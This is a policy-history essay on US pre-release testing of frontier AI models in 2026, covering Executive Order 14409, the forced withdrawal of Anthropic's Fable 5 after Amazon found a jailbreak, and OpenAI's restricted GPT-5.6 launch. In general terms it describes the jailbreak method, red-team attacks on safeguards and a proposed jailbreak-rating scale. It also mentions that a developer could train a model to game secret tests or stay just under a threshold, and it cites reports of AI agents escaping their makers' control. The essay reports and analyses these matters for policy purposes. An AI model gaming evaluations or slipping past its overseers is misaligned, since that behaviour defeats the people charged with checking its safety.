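When Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, he was a new president undoing his predecessor's work. Companies and foreign governments can plan for that because they know when elections are. But the page announcing the May 2026 agreements went up on a Tuesday and was gone by Friday, under the same president and commerce secretary. The administration had called for this kind of testing in its July 2025 Action Plan, and Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) described the new agreements as fulfilling that pledge. Less than two weeks after the page came down, Trump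 dropped a draft executive order on testing on the day he was due to sign it.

The May reversal was much milder than the one in 2025, which removed a legal duty rather than a web page. But voluntary agreements depend on publicity more than laws do, because companies comply with them mostly to avoid embarrassment. If the government will not say whether an agreement is still in force, a company can leave it without the public noticing.

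## Late May to July 2026: a voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

### The order Trump would not sign

The White House had invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on May 21, 2026, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. One person familiar with the discussions dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted," using a term for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

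Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full draft, which was already mild. The draft invited developers to give the government access to their models for up to 90 days. It also ruled out a licensing requirement, in words that Trump later signed unchanged. Sacks reportedly told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary framework might later become mandatory.

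OpenAI disagreed with Sacks and supported the order, according to Semafor. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, also supported it and joined more than 60 other conservative leaders in urging Trump to sign it. Someone in the industry questioned, in comments to Axios, whether a company that had shared a model with the US government for 90 days could also let allied governments test it during that time. If not, UK AISI would have been the most obvious body to lose access during those 90 days.

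Trump signed a revised version in private on June 2. The Washington lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the testing framework's drafters had to consult. The earlier draft of the order had named only the director of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. Sacks dropped his opposition after the cut to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, since Trump had signed "practically the same document."

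### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of Order 14409 puts three officials in charge of testing: the Treasury Secretary, the NSA director (acting for the Pentagon) and the CISA director (acting for Homeland Security). They had 60 days, until August 1, to set up the system. The text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI. The Treasury was a surprising choice, and an industry source asked Axios what expertise it had. One likely reason is that its secretary, Scott Bessent, was already leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos, largely because of the threat that cyberattacks posed to banks.

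Clause (a) requires the three officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the final determination and does not have to consult the Commerce Secretary. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning how it scored. Because the process measures only cyber capabilities, the government still had only CAISI's agreements to test for biological and chemical weapons risks.

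Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with developers, that would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

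Because the threshold is secret, a company has to ask to be sure whether its model is covered. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a company that offered two days would still comply.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, and leaves the date of the public release entirely to the company. Many reports got this timing wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, described government vetting for up to a month before the models' "public release."

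The order does not specify what happens if a test goes badly, or if the 30 days end before the testers have finished. According to the Brennan Center, a developer could apparently release the model anyway, but would know that doing so risked legal and financial retaliation.

Clause (c) bars officials from using section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," but it doesn't limit what they may do under other laws. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under those laws and denies outsiders any right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under a different statute without violating the order, and a company could not sue to enforce clause (c).

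Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who thought the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain control over AI development. Within two weeks, events seemed to support Thierer's warning.

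### Anthropic launches Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the launch several times beforehand and that nobody had objected. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

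Relations were already poor, and not only because of the dispute with the Pentagon. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a quarrel over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that Anthropic submitted, many of them abroad. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable launched.

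### Two days in June

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had its researchers test Fable. They found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested that he tell Bessent. He did so that day, and said he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models.

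Sources disagree about whether Amazon acted on its own. One told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

The two sides also give different accounts of Friday. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites Politico's report that Amodei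 had argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

### What the letter prohibited

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to a Bloomberg article reposted by News Times (2026). The requirement applied "until further notice," and violations could bring civil and criminal penalties.

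Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States. The controls therefore applied to a hospital in London, a German student in Ohio and many of Anthropic's own engineers. They made no exception for allies. Anthropic already barred users in China.

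The letter did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but Anthropic shut them out too because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

Officials very likely expected this. Sacks says they had already asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone, Americans included, and used export controls because that was the tool it had. On June 23, an Anthropic customer asked a court to decide whether the law allows this use.

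### How dangerous was the flaw?

Lutnick did not describe the threat in the letter. One of the rules the letter cites covers the risk of technology reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Semafor reported that some government officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

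The publicly known facts suggest that the flaw was minor. The method was mostly to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its faults. Fable found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a network need to ask.

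Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw and had itself shown Moussouris the report, but its explanation of why the flaw did little harm is plausible. Fable's filters deliberately block many harmless requests along with dangerous ones. Someone who gets slightly past them can get answers only to the harmless requests, and Anthropic says Amazon's method did no more than that. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong," according to the company.

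Some officials had a broader worry. One told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defenses first. That reason does not depend on Amazon's jailbreak and would have applied equally on June 8, when the government knew about the launch and did not object.

The jailbreak also does not explain why the controls covered Mythos 5. That version already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited the risk by choosing who could use it. The dispute over the list of partners is a better explanation. It also fits the government's later decision to allow Mythos 5 back first, for organizations it had approved.

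The episode was discouraging for anyone who hoped that testing before release would settle whether a model was safe enough to sell. Government testers had examined Fable, but a private company's report led the government to force it off the market three days after launch. The testers may have missed Amazon's method, or they may have seen similar behavior and thought it unimportant. The classified process under Order 14409 did not yet exist, because the order was only ten days old. No other agency formally reviewed the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the law did not require such a review.

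### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 Lutnick partly relented, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. In his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Fable remained under the original controls.

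Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On June 30 Lutnick informed Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post about working with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5."

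When it announced the return, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work beside government testers, provide computing power for their research, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. These promises are more detailed than the published terms of CAISI's agreements, but they do not specify how many days of early access the government would get.

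Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It has four proposed criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's method would have scored close to zero on the first criterion. A shared scale would have given both sides something more specific to argue about on June 12 than whether the flaw was "serious," though it might not have prevented the dispute.

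Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the controls could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic's cooperation had not protected it from the controls. But the company responded by offering the government more access, and OpenAI was about to hold back a model at officials' request.

### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies

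OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. In late June two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give the model at first only to a small number of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24 Lutnick spoke to Altman because he wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had, in Axios' words, "tested and approved" the model.

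The limited release began on June 26, the day Lutnick let some organizations back into Mythos 5. About 20 companies got access, each with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer individually. Steptoe noted that the list of companies was not public and that there was no way to apply to join it.

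OpenAI described the arrangement more gently, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers first needed government clearance.

OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. It did not think that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default," because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people defending computer networks. It complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and because it wanted to help the administration develop a "repeatable process" for later models.

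The restriction was broad compared with the danger that OpenAI described. The government's request covered Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, and the two cheaper and weaker versions, Terra and Luna. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it admitted that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

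CAISI ran further tests while the approved companies were using the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general launch. A White House official rejected the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies."

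OpenAI released all three versions to the public the next day (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). But OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, during which he said the company made many changes.

The final round of testing took place after the partners had the model but before the public did, which differs from the sequence in Order 14409. In practice, the government followed the common misreading of its own order. Testing in this sequence arguably makes more sense if the main worry is misuse by the public.

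### Who chooses the partners?

In the spring, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who got their strongest cyber models. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the White House was taking over that decision. One source expected future releases to need explicit government approval for each partner. CNBC's July 17 report appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

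The same report describes Gold Eagle, a government program launched that week to find and fix software flaws with private companies. Order 14409 had called for such a clearinghouse, but only to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. According to an anonymous source, Gold Eagle would also have the White House decide which companies could use new models. The order describes the choice of partners as a collaboration between the government and the developer.

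The government has good reasons to be involved. It knows which power companies and banks are most exposed, and it may know that a foreign firm has links to a hostile state. The South Korean case shows that a developer can miss such links, or at least judge them differently. But early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, so whoever controls the list can favor some companies and shut out their competitors.

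A White House official again told CNBC that the government did not approve releases and that all testing and meetings were voluntary. This did not fully answer CNBC's sources, who were describing control over who got a model early. The government could choose the first customers even if the company set the launch date.

### Was this licensing?

A growing number of critics from different political camps argued that the United States now had de facto licensing, because developers waited for permission to release frontier models even though no law required it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on June 26 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, was among the earliest to make the argument in full. It described the order as establishing an involuntary approval system under a voluntary name. It also complained that nobody, apparently including the administration,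 knew what a company had to do to get approval.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar conclusion three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). He argues that the restrictions on GPT-5.6 showed that the administration had not singled out Anthropic over their feud, as had seemed possible after June 12, since OpenAI had no such quarrel with the White House.

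Adam Conner made the longest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published later that summer by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he argues that the steps together amounted to one, because the government was setting the standards for models, choosing who got them early and deciding when companies could release them, all without a statute or public rules. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic also served as an implicit threat to everyone else. He worries most that an administration could abuse this power, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or by delaying a company whose competitor the president's family had invested in.

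The best reply is that an emergency measure and a request are not the same as a license. According to Sacks' account, reported by Tom's Hardware, the administration acted against Anthropic reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls as soon as the company fixed the flaw. It lifted them after 18 days. OpenAI received no legal order, and its broad launch came 13 days after the limited one. The government did not permanently block either company's models. Officials facing a new kind of risk without a finished procedure might reasonably ask for a short delay, and a company might reasonably agree.

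This reply is right about how the Anthropic case began. Anthropic launched both models without asking permission, so no licensing system was operating on June 9, even informally. The events of June 12 looked more like a product recall. However, the letter did require a license for foreign users, and Anthropic needed the government to "approve," in Lutnick's word, the models' return. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce," which seems fair because Lutnick had shown how quickly he could impose the controls.

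The GPT-5.6 case fits the critics' description much better. OpenAI had a model ready, did not want to restrict it, and waited until officials were satisfied. Fear of export controls was probably not its only reason for waiting. OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before June 12, and it had supported the order that Trump shelved in May. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had turned down a request to withdraw a model and the government had responded with a legal order the same day, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that the next request was optional.

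The short duration of the restrictions doesn't help the administration's case much, because licenses are often quick to obtain too. The more important question is whether the next developer with a model as strong as Mythos would feel free to release it without asking, and an official had already told Axios that such models would have to go through the administration. The White House's statements that companies decide for themselves were correct about the law but poorly described what OpenAI had just done.

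"De facto licensing" is a reasonable name for how the US government treated the strongest cyber models in June and July 2026, though two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system. A licensing law normally specifies what standard a company must meet, how to apply, how long the decision will take and how to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had no such rules to follow and had to negotiate with whichever officials were concerned at the time. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute.

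The change also made CAISI's work more important. In May it was a small office whose announcement the administration had deleted. By July its tests were part of the process that brought Fable back and preceded the general launch of GPT-5.6. But nobody outside the government knew what test results a model needed for release, or whether good results would be enough.

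## August to December 2026: an unpublished framework and a pledge of self-policing

Order 14409 gave officials until August 1, 2026, to write the voluntary framework for testing the most capable models before release. A White House official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said they finished on time. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

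The next day White House staff went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The order had told officials to develop the framework with developers, but according to Semafor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details just before the meeting.

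Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to companies that took part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described worries that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

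### The terms that leaked

People briefed on the meetings described some of the terms to Axios. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose developer does not release the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk." Order 14409 used a narrower threshold based only on cyber capabilities. The broader wording might bring in biological and chemical weapons, or it might just give officials more room to decide case by case.

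The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before, and Nvidia staff took part in the August 4 meetings. Lobbying may have contributed to the exclusion, but officials also had a practical reason for it. The US government has no authority over the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models, and burdening only American developers would help their Chinese rivals. Still, early testing matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them after release.

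During the review of up to 30 days, the government would limit which employees could use a model, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who opened it. To store models, the government would presumably need some companies to hand over their weights, which they refused to give Britain in 2023. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. This spared the White House from choosing between the Commerce Department and the security agencies, but a company that disputed a result would struggle to tell who had made the decision.

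Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. UK AISI's experience with Mythos Preview supports this, since a later version did much better at attacking simulated networks than an earlier one. But a company with a nearly finished model has a launch date, and is less likely to retrain it if the testers find a serious problem.

Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way. One of these probably involved Google, which said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Forlini. When CAISI took down the announcement of the agreements in May, Google did not confirm that its own was in force, but by July it was letting the government see at least one model before release.

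### Nine questions from the Senate

On the day the White House announced the framework, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials about it. In *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues (2026) asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. They wanted to know what standards a model had to meet, which laws the administration relied on, who made the decisions, whether outside experts could take part, and how a company could present evidence or appeal.

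In one question, the senators asked about changes that officials had asked a developer to make to a model, "formally or informally," especially under the threat of export controls. They wanted to know the legal authority for such requests and how the government recorded them. They had good reason to ask, because Sam Altman had said that OpenAI made many changes during its talks with the government over GPT-5.6, and the public does not know what most of them were.

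The senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns in June, but their main argument was commercial. They argued that if customers cannot predict when the government will cut off an American model, they will plan around the risk, and some will choose Chinese models. They cited a Chinese lab under US trade restrictions whose share price roughly doubled after the June 12 action against Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because Chinese models were improving quickly anyway and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the action. The general point doesn't depend on the share price, since a hospital or bank that builds its systems around one model needs some idea of what could cut off its access.

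The 30 days ran out in early September and the framework was still secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10. That month an unusually broad group of organizations signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), including Public Citizen and Demand Progress, which generally favor more regulation of business, and the R Street Institute, which generally favors less. The signers would have disagreed about what the framework should require, but they all wanted it made public.

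### The records the government withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records unless an exemption applies. It filed its request on August 7. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

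The government produced 132 pages within two weeks. Protect Democracy gave them to the AI critic Gary Marcus. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was astonished by the speed but found that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly." In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms for companies joining the Gold Eagle program, the lists of trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle.

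On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. In such cases the government has to supply an index that describes each record it is withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index, which covers 60 pages:

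- **The framework.** This is a seven-page document dated July 31, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models."
- **A draft executive order.** It is dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing. The government cites it as the record that covers legal authority.
- **Messages about trusted partners.** There are 28 of these, nearly all emails to AI companies, dated from June 25 to September 17. They identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

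The index lists no terms for joining Gold Eagle.

To withhold the framework, the government claimed exemptions for national security, for information that another statute protects, and for internal deliberations. It maintained that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release, and it warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." That warning is plausible for some details, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them or to stay just below the threshold. It is less plausible for the whole document, which White House staff had already discussed with a group of companies. Order 14409 requires officials to classify the process for measuring cyber capabilities, but it does not require them to keep the rest secret.

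The messages about partners are the most revealing entries in the index, even without their contents. In July a White House official had insisted that the government did not approve releases, but the index shows that officials did clear the companies that got models early, from the day before the limited release of GPT-5.6 until at least six weeks after the framework was final. The entries are also the best public clue to when the system began operating, because they show that officials were clearing partners well before they finished writing the rules.

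The index does support the administration on one point. Its stated reason for withholding the names is that they come from confidential customer lists the companies submitted. If the companies proposed the partners and officials checked them, the process was closer to the collaboration described in the order than to the government dictating who got access. The index does not show whether officials ever rejected a name.

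The draft order does little to answer the question about legal authority. Government lawyers may well have discussed the subject thoroughly in it, but the exemption for legal advice keeps that discussion private, so the public still cannot tell what law, if any, officials think would let them stop a company from choosing its own early customers.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions as of November 6. In October, Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed some things outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

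### What the testing center may still publish

The secrecy began before the framework existed. On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put Order 14409 into effect. Cairncross's office had proposed a rival testing center in May. Gizmodo, summarizing the Journal's report, connected the instruction to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing internally.

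The center still published some work, though later accounts often describe a complete halt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article, describes the center as having "stopped publishing its research." CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). On July 23 it published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, which it updated in August. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14, and two newer documents under the center's current name: guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift," meaning how much a model improves what a person could do without it. The draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

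All three assessments since June are of Chinese models whose developers publish the weights. The simplest explanation is that officials exempted such models, or never meant the instruction to cover them. The timing supports this. The pause was supposed to last while the government implemented the order, but the GLM-5.2 assessment came out two weeks before the framework was ready. If the pause had expired, the first new report would more likely have come in August.

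It is harder to establish whether the instruction still blocks reports on American models. NIST's list shows none since June, but CAISI had rarely published any before then. Its last full reports on individual American models covered its joint tests with UK AISI in 2024. After it was renamed in 2025, its published assessments focused on Chinese models and included American ones for comparison.

CAISI evidently can still publish research, but those comparisons suggest that it is reluctant to name the companies when it reports what the newest American models can do. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation gave separate scores for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were then among the best American models. The summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment names GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which were five to seven months old. The Kimi K3 report, by CAISI and UK AISI, describes the strongest American models only as an unnamed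 group and gives their average number of steps on a simulated attack, although UK AISI has published such results by name elsewhere.

Withholding these scores probably does little for security. An attacker who sees a model's score on a practice network learns that the model is good at hacking, which the developers announce themselves, but not how to carry out an attack. Secrecy is easier to justify for a particular jailbreak or an unfixed software flaw. Senator Budd, who wanted CAISI's work published "to the extent possible," argued that open results help other researchers and testing organizations. Published results would also let people check what companies report about government tests. When CAISI researchers examined Fable's safeguards in June, for example, the public learned of their favorable verdict from Anthropic.

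CAISI also seems to have stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The DeepSeek evaluation had included such results, and Trump's own AI Action Plan had asked for them, but the published summaries for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 cover capabilities and safeguards instead. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports of the change in an August 13 letter to Lutnick. He asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and why officials had blocked its reports.

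### A center without a permanent director

The center was in a weak position to defend its work after losing two directors. In April the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward that company. Burns' successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Khanna's letter uses both "resigned" and "ousted" to describe Fall's departure, while ABC News reports a resignation.

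Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head while still running the whole institute. In August the administration was reportedly several weeks from nominating a permanent director, but in November it still had not filled the post, and other staff had left too. The budget remained at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on UK AISI.

Having only a part-time director matters because the director has to decide which findings are serious enough to take to a company's chief executive, and argue for the center when other agencies want its work. In May and June, CAISI lost its announcement and then some of its freedom to publish, even though it had a full-time director.

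In autumn 2026 the center took its current name, CAISSI, which replaces "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence." According to NIST, the tasks on the center's mission page are nearly the same as those Lutnick set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI." The change therefore seems cosmetic, unlike the 2025 renaming, which came with a new list of priorities. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, so the new name might mislead people into thinking the center ignores ordinary models.

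In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The center formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

Critics worried that politicians would influence technical judgments, and that the center might change or tone down its findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought an office that the president's staff listen to might get more attention, and perhaps more money, than a small unit inside a measurement agency.

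Both views have some support in the events of 2026. CAISI badly needed a patron. It had expertise and agreements with the leading companies, but Order 14409 put three other agencies in charge of testing and did not mention CAISI. A White House office that relied on CAISI's results would have a reason to protect it. But CAISI's place in the Commerce Department had not kept the White House from intervening. Cairncross had already helped impose the halt on its reports, so critics may be overestimating how much independence it still had.

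The informality is the most worrying part, because an official can discourage an unwelcome finding without leaving a record while the Commerce Department can still say that the center answers to Commerce. If a statute or written order put the center under a White House office, Congress could at least ask that office why a report had not appeared. The fairest test would be whether the center publishes something unflattering about a leading American model, which it has not done since the two reports of 2024.

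### American testers first

The new American arrangements also affected Britain. When the White House briefed companies in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner, and the British government did not respond to Axios' questions about it. In September the US government reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI saw them.

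UK AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch on September 1, and it ran short of time when it examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The evidence is too weak to blame the American request for either outcome, since a company can run short of time before a launch for many reasons.

Still, testing second would hurt UK AISI, because its deepest tests take several weeks. If American testers use most of the time between a model's completion and its release, UK AISI must either rush or publish its results after customers have started using the model. Britain's memoranda of understanding offer little protection, because they are not legally binding and American companies have more to fear from the US government than from the British one.

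The US government has a reasonable case for seeing American models first. The companies are in its jurisdiction, and it may want to fix its own systems before word of a new capability spreads. But CAISI has relied on the much larger British team since 2024, and the joint Kimi K3 assessment shows the two teams still worked together well in July. Simultaneous testing would give American officials the same early warning and a second opinion.

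### The September 29 accord

By September, reports of AI agents getting out of their makers' control had given the public another reason to worry about AI. On September 29 Trump met AI executives at the White House, with House Speaker Mike Johnson present, and announced an agreement. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety standards signed by the president and the leaders of the country's largest AI companies. The article's headline includes the description "almost like a constitution."

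The accord provides for both internal and external reviews, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The value of an external review depends mainly on how independent the reviewer is. A reviewer whom the company picks and pays, and who sees only what the company provides, will probably miss more than one who can demand access and publish the results.

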